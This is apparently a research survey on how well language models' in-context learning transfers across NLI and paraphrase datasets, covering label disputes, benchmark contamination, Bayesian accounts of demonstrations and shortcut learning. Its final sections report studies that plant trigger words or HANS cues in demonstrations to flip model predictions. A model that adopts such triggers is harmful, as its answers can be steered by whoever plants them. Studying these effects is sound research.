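People disagree about some of these labels. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 development items from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one SNLI item, the caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." The original label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators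 chose neutral. The opposite error also occurs. In an MNLI item, a man sees someone cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he saw him preparing to fire. The original label was neutral, but 94 of the new annotators chose entailment.

| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Items relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 24.97% | 31.77% |
| Changed labels as a share of the whole development set | 3.78% | 5.08% |
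| Another 100 annotators' majority matched the original label | 77.5% | 66% |
| Another 100 annotators' majority matched the new label | 94% | 86% |

(The last two rows come from samples of 200 items.)

A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI, if the labels of all the other items are right. These ceilings differ by little more than a point, so disputed labels can't produce a large drop between the two datasets. They matter more when the test set has cleaner labels. HANS gets its labels from templates, so disputed labels lower only the SNLI score. With those labels corrected, GPT-4o's drop of 2.9 points from SNLI to HANS could be nearer seven if its SNLI errors include most of the disputed items.

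Challenge sets selected from existing data can have the opposite problem, because the selection can concentrate labelling errors. PISP contains only items whose label differs from the one the wording suggests, and mislabelled items are especially likely to fit that description. For example, if 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a filter for surprising labels keeps 200 items, including 30 of the mislabelled ones, the error rate rises from 4% to 15%. Nobody seems to have measured the actual error rate in PISP, but mislabelled items could account for part of the drop there.

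Wrong test labels also make the demonstration loss look slightly smaller than it is. If a fraction *ε* of the labels in a two-label task are wrong at random, a true accuracy of *a* is measured as *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*a*. Any difference between two prompts is then multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*, so with 5% wrong labels, a ten-point loss is measured as nine points.

Better annotation wouldn't remove all of these disagreements. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that disagreements often persist when more people rate an item or raters see more context. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) reports that annotators also often disagree about paraphrases, even with extensive manuals. When Michail and colleagues had a semantics expert and a student label the 338 very similar pairs in STS-H, the two disagreed on 56, or about one in six.

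The evidence on label errors in QQP is less direct. Some researchers look for contradictions, such as when question A is labelled as matching B, and B as matching C, but A and C are labelled as different. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) reports 214 such conflicts in the training set, and *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) reports 88 problematic labels there and two in the test set. These are few among 400,000 pairs, but the method misses any error that doesn't contradict another label. Graded judgments would give a better measure. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes 500 QQP pairs that four annotators each rated from −5 to 5, and one could count how many labels change as the threshold for a paraphrase rises.

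PAWS labels look sound by comparison. In the QQP version, individual raters matched the majority 95.8% of the time after Zhang and colleagues removed pairs that divided the raters. Michail and colleagues suspect that a few labels are wrong, though. In one pair, the first sentence is "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and the second is "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". PAWS labels them as different, but all three prompts produced the opposite label. The PAWS label is defensible, because wz. 1902 is a type of gun and the second sentence makes little sense if read literally. Michail and colleagues also found that a classifier generalised worse when trained on Llama 3's labels than on the original ones, which suggests that the originals are mostly good.

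### What models have already seen

*WinoWhat* (2025) explains that a model's exposure to a benchmark can range from seeing a description of the task to training on the labelled items. Instruction tuning often involves training on labelled items. Google's 2021 FLAN collection includes training data from SNLI, MNLI, RTE, ANLI, QQP, MRPC and the Wikipedia version of PAWS. T0, an open model from the same year, was tuned on QQP, MRPC and PAWS, but its makers held back the inference datasets for testing. A model tuned on such a collection may have learned a dataset's labelling rule before it is shown any demonstrations.

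Such training doesn't guarantee robustness. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-11B on ten datasets, nine of which had supplied training data for its instruction tuning. The model did much better on the original test items than on sets of slightly edited versions, though the second test is harder by design because one mistake fails the whole set. They chose Mistral-7B for their other prompting tests partly because its developers reported not training it on collections like T0. In the more plausible of their two results, Mistral-7B still scored 21 points lower on PAWS than on QQP.

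Exposure during pre-training is harder to check. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for it in several ways. They removed a word that appeared nowhere else in the item and asked Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model, to restore it. They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, another open model, for exact 13-word matches with the items.

| Dataset | Missing words restored (%) | Premises found (%) | Long hypotheses found |
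|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 29.0 | 21 | 18 of 448 |
| RTE | 32.4 | 24 | 3 of 25 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 34.0 | 72 | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 31.3 | 71 | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 26.6 | 34 | 3 of 228 |
| MRPC | 27.5 | – | – |

The figures for ANLI's premises in the first two rounds are high because those premises come from Wikipedia, which any large training set contains. The search seldom found the hypotheses, which crowdworkers wrote for the dataset. This kind of search misses reworded copies, and the table has no figures for SNLI, HANS, QQP or PAWS.

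Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then tested whether exposure made models more robust. They removed or shuffled words and compared how much accuracy four open models lost on items with known and unknown premises. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance. This result does not support the idea that models cope with MNLI because they remember it, although the experiment tested damaged sentences rather than a change of dataset.

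Their most direct evidence comes from 368 new items based on text written after 1 September 2026. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on those written to MNLI's instructions and 81.5% on MNLI itself. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, scored 98.2% and 71.8%. If the MNLI scores came from memory, the new items should have been harder. They were easier partly because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only items on which volunteers agreed with the intended label, removing about one in seven, whereas MNLI still contains disputed items. The comparison therefore also suggests that many of the errors strong models make on MNLI are disagreements about labels, though the new sentences may also have been plainer.

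### Which way exposure biases the results

Suppose a model scores 85% on its source dataset. On a test dataset it has never seen, it scores 65% with borrowed demonstrations and 75% with the dataset's own, so the total drop is 20 points and the demonstration loss is 10. Now suppose the model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test items. It then scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 72% with borrowed demonstrations and 80% with the dataset's own, which reduces the total drop to 13 points and the demonstration loss to 8.

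| Quantity | Model has seen the source dataset | Model has seen the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Total drop | Too large | Too small |
| Difficulty difference | Too large | Too small |
| Demonstration loss | No direct effect | Usually too small |
| Gain over zero-shot prompting | No direct effect | Usually too small |

The demonstration loss could come out too large if the test dataset's own examples help the model recognise the dataset and recall its answers. PAWS may be another exception, because its QQP version reuses Quora questions, and a model that remembers a question together with its true duplicate might more readily accept a scrambled version as a duplicate.

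### Which losses survive

Neither different labelling rules nor prior exposure to the data fully explains the drop from QQP to PAWS. The drop averages 19 points in Honda and Oka's tests, far more than errors in the PAWS labels could produce, and prior exposure to PAWS would normally have made it smaller. Familiarity with QQP could have inflated the source score, but it wouldn't explain why four of the five models do worse on PAWS than a program that always answers no. A mismatch in strictness probably contributes several points, but this is a fault of the prompt that a clearer definition might fix.

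The 18 to 20 points that OpenAI's older models lost from MNLI to ANLI also look real. The models used the same three labels on both datasets, people had checked ANLI's labels, and its source passages are if anything more familiar than MNLI's. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 14-point drop on HANS is also hard to blame on the dataset's labels, which come from templates, although lenient SNLI examples like the one about headphones may have encouraged the model to accept too many inferences. Drops of two or three points between inference datasets can't be taken as real losses, because disputed labels alone could create or hide them.

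The near-zero demonstration losses on ANLI and WANLI are limited evidence that examples transfer well between datasets. Earlier exposure to these datasets would push the losses towards zero, and both use MNLI's labels in much the same sense, so MNLI examples did not give the model a conflicting labelling rule. The source of the examples mattered more where the expected answers differed, as in answer length on NewsQA or how strictly paraphrases were judged on MRPC.

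## What do models take from demonstrations that carries over?

Demonstrations mainly help a model identify which task to do and what its answers should look like. Examples from SNLI and MNLI give nearly the same information about the task and the form of the answers, which would explain why using examples from another inference dataset lowers accuracy so little. Models can also pick up a rule from the particular examples in the prompt, and that rule may fail on a similar dataset. In a 2026 sentiment experiment, several models scored more than 40 points lower when given correct examples from the wrong set of sentences.

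### Recognising a task or learning a rule

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways models use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and does it the way it learned to in pre-training. In task learning, it uses the examples to work out a new rule for assigning labels. If a model already knows how to judge entailment, it only has to recognize the task in an SNLI prompt. It would have to learn a new rule if the prompt instead labeled a pair "yes" whenever the hypothesis was longer than the premise.

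Recognition depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i,y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations should therefore make no difference to a model that only recognises tasks.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They isolated recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels from the usual set. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about ten points above guessing, but larger models and longer prompts did hardly any better. They isolated learning by removing all description of the task and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. Accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and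 OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels.

Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more slowly with model size on natural language inference than on sentiment analysis. Pan and colleagues conclude that natural language inference depends more on what models learned in pre-training, so the source of the examples should matter less for that task.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that in-context learning works worse where the competition is stronger.

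### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. In their theory, a hidden "concept" governs each document in the pre-training data, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. If *θ* stands for a possible task, a simplified version of their formula is:

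$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x, D)$$

The factor *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) describes how the model would answer the test item if it were sure the task was *θ*, and *p*(*θ* | *x*, *D*) is the probability of that task given the prompt. Changing the source dataset affects only *p*(*θ* | *x*, *D*), so any demonstration loss must come from that factor. If an item is hard even when the task is clear, the difficulty comes from *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*).

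Each demonstration changes the odds between tasks. If *θ*\* is the task that the demonstrations come from, then after *n* of them the odds of another task *θ* are roughly:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta^* \mid D)} \approx \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n r}$$

Here *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the examples fit *θ*\* better, *r* is negative and the odds of the wrong task shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if the examples distinguish the tasks clearly enough to outweigh the mismatch between ordinary text and a prompt that lists unrelated examples.

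For example, suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to a loose and a strict definition of paraphrase. The Sheldon Cooper questions are paraphrases under both, so they barely change the odds. The condo and townhouse questions are labeled yes in QQP. If that label had probability 0.9 under the loose definition and 0.1 under the strict one (invented numbers), this single demonstration would move the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favor of the loose definition.

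Now suppose the model gets a scrambled pair from PAWS, and would say yes with probability 0.6 under the loose definition and 0.1 under the strict one. With the QQP demonstrations, the probability of yes is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the model wrongly answers yes. If PAWS demonstrations had reduced the probability of the loose definition to 0.2, that probability would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the model would correctly answer no.

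For SNLI and MNLI, the same reasoning predicts almost no demonstration loss, because both sets of examples indicate the same task. It also predicts that extra examples stop helping once the model assigns nearly all its probability to one task. Some wrong labels should do little harm, because the inputs and label words also provide evidence of the task. Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples reduce the error for a similar reason.

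If models rely on task learning, the source dataset should matter more. A rule learned from SNLI pairs would suit SNLI best, so examples from the test dataset should work better than examples from another dataset. That advantage should grow with the number of examples and the size of the model.

The formula describes recognition if *θ* ranges over a few dozen familiar tasks, but it describes learning if *θ* ranges over every possible rule for labelling sentence pairs. Xie and colleagues assume that pre-training included the right task, and that the demonstrations and the test item share it. The second assumption fails when two datasets use different labelling rules.

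*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) points out that models may also commit to the most probable task instead of averaging over all possible tasks. A model that averages would become more lenient gradually as QQP examples accumulate, while one that commits to a single task would switch abruptly.

### Random labels and random sentences

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min and colleagues. They tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, using two methods for each. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. They evaluated the models on 26 datasets, including MRPC and RTE, but ran the two largest on only six of these. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations.

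Replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. In follow-up tests, even demonstrations whose labels were all wrong did better than no demonstrations, although GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations, using nine of the datasets:

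| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|
| Random English words as labels | Direct method: loss of 5 to 16 points. Channel method: loss of at most 2 |
| Random sentences from a news corpus as inputs | Loss of 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Replacing the inputs with random sentences is a much more drastic change than using demonstrations from another dataset. In a financial news sentiment task, one replacement input described a colour-printed lithograph in very good condition and was labelled "neutral". Nobody could work out the task from examples like that. As described, the method also replaces each input with a single random sentence, so an RTE demonstration would no longer contain two texts to compare.

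SNLI demonstrations in a HANS prompt still show a premise, a hypothesis and a label that correctly relates them. In the Bayesian account, they keep nearly all of the evidence about the task, while random sentences remove most of it. Similarity of topic matters less, since examples from either MNLI or ContractNLI make it clear that the task is inference, even though the two datasets have very different text.

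Random labels sometimes have a larger effect, as on the financial dataset, where they lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues found that the gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, reversed labels led PaLM to wrong answers, so its predictions must have depended on how inputs and labels were paired.

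Min and colleagues leave open whether models learn from a prompt, because the answer depends on how learning is defined. The models they tested seemed to learn little about which label goes with which input, but they adapted to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format.

### Choosing among functions already learned

Experiments with numbers can test for learning more strictly because the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on one type of function (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks). They then gave each model examples of a type it had not seen. A model trained on linear functions and shown a quadratic one had about the same error as a linear function fitted directly to the examples.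 It used the examples to find the best linear approximation and did not learn that the function was quadratic.

A model trained on all three types of function was also tested on four new types, including cubic and square-root functions. It did about as well as the best of the models trained on a single type, so it seems to have used the examples to select the most suitable of the three types.

For a simplified case in which all the functions are linear, they analysed how a prompt changes the weights that a model gives to two functions, *α* and *β*:

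$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp(\Psi_{\text{inputs}} + \Psi_{\text{fit}})$$

The original weights are *π* and the new ones are *π̃*. With enough examples, Ψ<sub>inputs</sub> favours the function that the model learned on inputs more like those in the prompt. Under some further assumptions, Ψ<sub>fit</sub> favours the function with the lower error on the examples. (This is what they mean by a preference for low "test error".)

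The inputs term sums contributions from the demonstrations and the test item. With eight demonstrations, the test item supplies only one of the nine. If language models behave similarly, SNLI examples could lead a model to treat a HANS item much like a photo caption, even though the two look quite different.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real language models. They labelled sentences by sentiment, subject or location, using meaningless strings as labels. For instance, a sentence about a basketball league in Kenya could count as neutral, sports or African. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers followed the correct criterion much more closely than the other two. The model had presumably learned all three criteria in pre-training, so it only had to choose between them.

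Llama-3-8B failed to learn an unfamiliar rule when Wang and colleagues used a random mathematical rule to assign random words to ten label words. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same words with their labels, so that it could look up the answer. However, the rule depended on 30 of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and no person could have guessed it either. A model that can't learn this rule may still be able to learn a slightly stricter definition of paraphrase.

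This work also suggests another explanation for success with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which is that the model judges sentiment as usual, finds a demonstration with the same sentiment and copies its label. In simulations, models learned to do this with new labels if they had trained on enough different ones, but they failed if the underlying function was also new. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that success with arbitrary labels might be an advanced form of recognition. The sentiment swap by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models lost almost no performance, therefore fits both explanations.

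### How many extra examples does a shift require?

If a model can adapt to a shift by using more examples, it matters how many it needs. *Bigger Is Safer* derives an answer for linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. The tasks are linear regressions, each defined by a list of *d* weights. The shift *ρ* is the Wasserstein distance between the expected and the actual distribution of these weights, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The worst-case error is at most:

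$$\text{error without the shift} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations and *m* measures the model's capacity. The number of extra demonstrations needed to keep the error down grows with *ρ*², so doubling the shift *ρ* quadruples it. The *C*₁ term of the bound doesn't contain *N*, so extra demonstrations can't reduce it, but a larger model can.

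Simulated regression problems followed the square law. Larger models needed fewer extra examples, with the coefficient of *ρ*² falling from about 1,195 for the smallest model to 675 for the largest.

The tests on 21 pretrained language models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, provide much weaker support. They measure what fraction of the labels in a prompt can be flipped before accuracy falls below 70%, which doesn't test the square law. With eight demonstrations, this fraction rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.59 for the 3-billion-parameter one. But according to the description of the experiment, at most half of the labels were flipped, so it is unclear how the fraction could exceed 0.5.

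The reported correlation of 0.90 between ordinary accuracy and robustness also follows partly from the definition of robustness, because a model that scores below 70% with correct labels counts as unable to tolerate any flipping. A model that ignores the labels and relies on recognition would do very well on this test, as *Bigger Is Safer* acknowledges for sentiment analysis. The results are consistent with larger models being more robust, but they provide little evidence about a change of dataset.

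*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that the error with a few demonstrations stays limited when the test tasks resemble the pre-training tasks. It does not cover demonstrations borrowed from another dataset either.

### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu and colleagues changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every label correct. For sentiment analysis, they edited sentences from SST-2 to change the sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but becomes negative when "can" is changed to "can't". Each prompt stated the task explicitly and had 32 demonstrations. They tested 15 models and randomly selected the examples to replace 100 times.

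They tested on both the original and the edited sentences, so their tables supply all the scores needed to calculate demonstration losses in both directions. This is rare. The table gives accuracy in % for seven of the models:

| Model | Original → original | Edited → original | Loss on original | Edited → edited | Original → edited | Loss on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 88.7 | 48.0 | 40.7 |
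| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 37.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 93.9 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 96.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 28.8 | 46.1 | −17.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

These losses are far larger than any on ANLI or WANLI. On the edited sentences, 11 of the 15 models did better with edited demonstrations. The original ones left 11 models below their zero-shot accuracy. (The mixed results by model family described earlier also come from the edited sentences. On the original sentences, ordinary demonstrations lowered accuracy for only one model, by 0.2 points.)

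A simple rule could produce these errors. If every demonstration that contains "wonderful" is positive, a model may learn to rely on that word and ignore "can't". Several models scored below 50% on the edited sentences, which is consistent with such a rule. Edited demonstrations could teach a model the opposite, that "wonderful" indicates a negative review. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may treat the reversal of sentiment as part of the task and then apply it to ordinary sentences.

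Irrelevant examples did much less harm to the smaller models than relevant, correct ones with a misleading pattern. When neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all 32 inputs, Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6% on the original sentences and every other model scored at least 94.9%, so the models were not simply confused about the task.

This was a severe test, though, because the edited sentences shared on average 87% of their distinct words and punctuation marks with the originals. The published examples also appear to come from a template, so a test item may closely resemble a demonstration with the opposite label. The test set may have had only 110 sentences, which is consistent with all the zero-shot scores.

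The effects were smaller on logic problems, where the edits added irrelevant facts without changing the answer. On the hardest of these problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 85.9% to 84.6%. On complex maths problems, adding irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B version stayed at about 56%.

### Which observations separate the two accounts?

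| Observation | Recognition of a familiar task | Learning a rule from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI examples do as well as the test dataset's own on ANLI and WANLI | Expected | Possible if the rule is general or the models barely use the examples |
| Random labels do little harm to smaller models | Expected | Not expected |
| Random labels do more harm to larger models | Not expected | Expected |
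| Larger models transfer meaningless labels between two sets of film reviews | Possible, by copying the label of a similar example | Expected |
| Llama-3-8B fails on a random mathematical rule | Expected | Not expected, though the rule was extremely hard |
| Correct but edited sentences do more harm than neutral facts | Not expected if the task is just "sentiment analysis" | Expected |

The results with random labels best distinguish the accounts. In these results, recognition seems to provide most of the benefit in smaller models, while larger models also use the pairing of inputs and labels. The largest models in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues were still among the most robust, so this difference doesn't mean that larger models transfer worse.

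The results with edited sentences count against recognition only if the tasks a model could recognize are as broad as "sentiment analysis". A Bayesian model that distinguished "sentiment in plain statements" from "sentiment in negated statements" could produce the same losses. Llama 3 8B's stricter judgments after seeing PAWS examples are similarly ambiguous, because the model may have selected a strict definition it already had or learned one from the examples.

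Shuffling the labels of QQP demonstrations before testing on PAWS would help decide between these explanations. If the Quora questions merely lead the model to choose a loose definition of paraphrase, it should accept about as many scrambled pairs as before. If the model learns to be lenient from pairs like the condo and townhouse questions, shuffling should noticeably change its answers on PAWS.

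## Do demonstrations teach shortcuts that fail on the next dataset?

Demonstrations can teach a shortcut, but the clearest cases involve cues that researchers planted in the prompt. When the cues came from HANS, GPT-4 usually ignored them, and it sometimes did better with lopsided demonstrations than with none. It failed badly on only one type of item, and it was already failing on that type without demonstrations. Some shortcuts are in the model's weights, so better demonstrations may recover only part of the lost accuracy.

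### Four examples that fit two rules

Suppose a prompt contains these four invented demonstrations:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Every hypothesis word in the premise? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse and the pilot sang. | The nurse sang. | Yes | Entailment |
| A boy is kicking a red ball in the park. | A boy is kicking a ball. | Yes | Entailment |
| Two women are eating lunch outside. | The women are sisters. | No | Non-entailment |
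| A man is sleeping on a train. | A man is driving a car. | No | Non-entailment |

The four labels are correct, but a rule that only checks for word overlap would also produce them. That rule fails on a HANS-style test item from *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), with the premise "The lawyer saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer". It predicts entailment, but the correct label is non-entailment.

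In the Bayesian account, demonstrations that fit both rules equally well leave the odds between them where they started:

$$\frac{p(\text{overlap}\mid D)}{p(\text{meaning}\mid D)}=\frac{p(\text{overlap})}{p(\text{meaning})}$$

Forty more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. A single pair such as "The judge called the doctor" and "The doctor called the judge", labelled non-entailment, would contradict the overlap rule. An entailment example with new words, like the one in SNLI's instructions that pairs dogs with "animals outdoors", would help less. It shows that entailment doesn't require overlap, but a model could still treat full overlap as proof of entailment and so fail on HANS.

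Ordinary prompts rarely contain a counterexample to the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a higher count of 727 for MNLI, and 247 similar counterexamples for QQP. Eight random MNLI demonstrations therefore have between a 0.5% and 1.5% chance of including a counterexample.

But examples that support the shortcut are rare too. Pairs with full overlap, of either kind, make up about 0.6% of MNLI by the first count, so only about one prompt in 20 would contain any. If a model fails on HANS after eight random MNLI examples, it probably didn't learn the strict overlap rule from them. It could have picked up a looser version, since entailed hypotheses tend to reuse more of the premise. (*Syntactic Data Augmentation* suggests that crowdworkers reused words to save effort.)

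### Which rule do models follow when both fit?

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this on two GPT-3 models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They chose 16 demonstrations on which two rules, *h*₁ and *h*₂, always agree, then tested the models on 1,200 items on which the rules always disagree. The share of answers matching each rule shows which one the model followed, and 50% means no preference. The labels were "1" and "0", which gave no hint about the rule.

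When the MNLI demonstrations fitted both entailment and word overlap, davinci followed overlap on 69.5% of the test items, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did so on 39.2%. Replacing the meaningless labels with "yes" and "no" as answers to "Entailed?" changed these figures by less than four points, so the labels don't explain the result. In reviews, both models almost always followed sentiment instead of final punctuation (98% and 99%), so how often they follow a shortcut depends on the task.

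They then replaced half of the demonstrations with pairs on which the rules disagree, labelled by entailment. The share of answers that followed overlap fell to 45.1% for davinci and 26.9% for text-davinci-002. Demonstrations clearly affect which rule a model follows, but eight counterexamples did not eliminate answers that followed overlap. When half of the demonstrations instead supported overlap against entailment, text-davinci-002 followed overlap on 51.9% of items, only about 13 points more than with the ambiguous prompt.

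### HANS cues tied to one label

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts in which a HANS construction always came with the same label. An "entailment-tied" prompt combined eight entailment examples of one construction from HANS with eight non-entailment examples from SNLI. A "non-entailment-tied" prompt used non-entailment examples from HANS and entailment examples from SNLI instead. All the labels were correct. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 entailment and 1,000 non-entailment items with the same construction, using five random sets of demonstrations.

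A model that followed the planted cue completely would give the same answer to every test item. It would score 50% overall, with a gap of 100 points between its accuracy on the two labels. The table shows this gap in points, without its direction:

| Construction | GPT-3.5: no demonstrations | Entailment-tied | Non-entailment-tied | GPT-4: no demonstrations | Entailment-tied | Non-entailment-tied |
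|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clause, words reordered | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative clause, unbroken run | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause after a verb | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

On the first four constructions, the lopsided prompts did not hurt GPT-4's accuracy and often improved it. Prompts that tied the cue to non-entailment raised its accuracy from 95% to 100% on unbroken runs and from 96% to 100% on prepositional phrases. The demonstrations were still correct examples of a difficult construction, and GPT-4 seems to have learned from them without adopting the cue. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead, and the same prompts lowered its accuracy from 100% to 95% on passives and from 89% to 85% on prepositional phrases.

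The worst result was on sentences with a clause after a verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail that the tourists did. With non-entailment-tied prompts, GPT-4 scored 51% and gave nearly every item the same answer. But it had scored only 58% without demonstrations. The accuracy and the gap together imply that it already misclassified about 84% of the items with one of the two labels, and that the demonstrations raised this to about 98%.

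The same prompts raised GPT-3.5 from 59% to 78% on this construction. The two models probably responded differently because they started with opposite tendencies. GPT-3.5 leaned towards entailment, so examples labelled non-entailment corrected it, while GPT-4 already leaned towards non-entailment and the examples pushed it further. Consistent with this, prompts that tied the construction to entailment raised GPT-4 to 67% and lowered GPT-3.5 to 56%.

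All the HANS examples in a prompt had one label and all the SNLI examples had the other, so the style of the sentences predicted the label as reliably as the construction did. A model could have learned that short sentences about lawyers and tourists are always labeled entailment. This makes GPT-4's good results more impressive, but the bad ones don't show which cue the model used.

### Planted triggers and model size

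Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used cues that have nothing to do with the task. They added a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the demonstrations with one label, then added it to test items with a different label. Most of the experiments used four demonstrations. Averaging their results over three sets of film and product reviews gives:

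| Model | Accuracy on ordinary items (%) | Drop with a planted word | Drop with a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT 1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT 13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

They conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence for this is limited. GPT-2 base scored near chance even on ordinary items, so the small drop in its score with a planted word doesn't show robustness. Among the OPT models, the drop with a planted sentence barely changes with size, and the drop with a planted word rises only at 13 billion parameters. In two tests where the model had to copy a name or date out of a sentence, a planted word generally lowered scores less for the larger OPT models. On a director-naming task, for example, the drop shrank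 from 15.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 6.6 at 13 billion.

Two controls show that the models learned the trigger from the prompt. Prompts with the trigger had little effect on accuracy on ordinary test items, and with ordinary prompts, accuracy fell by less than 4% on test items with the trigger. The large drops appeared only when both the prompt and the test item contained it. One example with the trigger out of eight was enough to cause them, and it caused larger drops than four did. Choosing prompts that scored well on ordinary items didn't help, so good accuracy on the source dataset doesn't protect against these drops. Using more demonstrations generally made them smaller.

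A talk by He reports similar results for GPT-3. Planted cues such as punctuation did less damage when there were 32 demonstrations instead of eight, when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "1" and "0", or when the cue was less common and less reliable.

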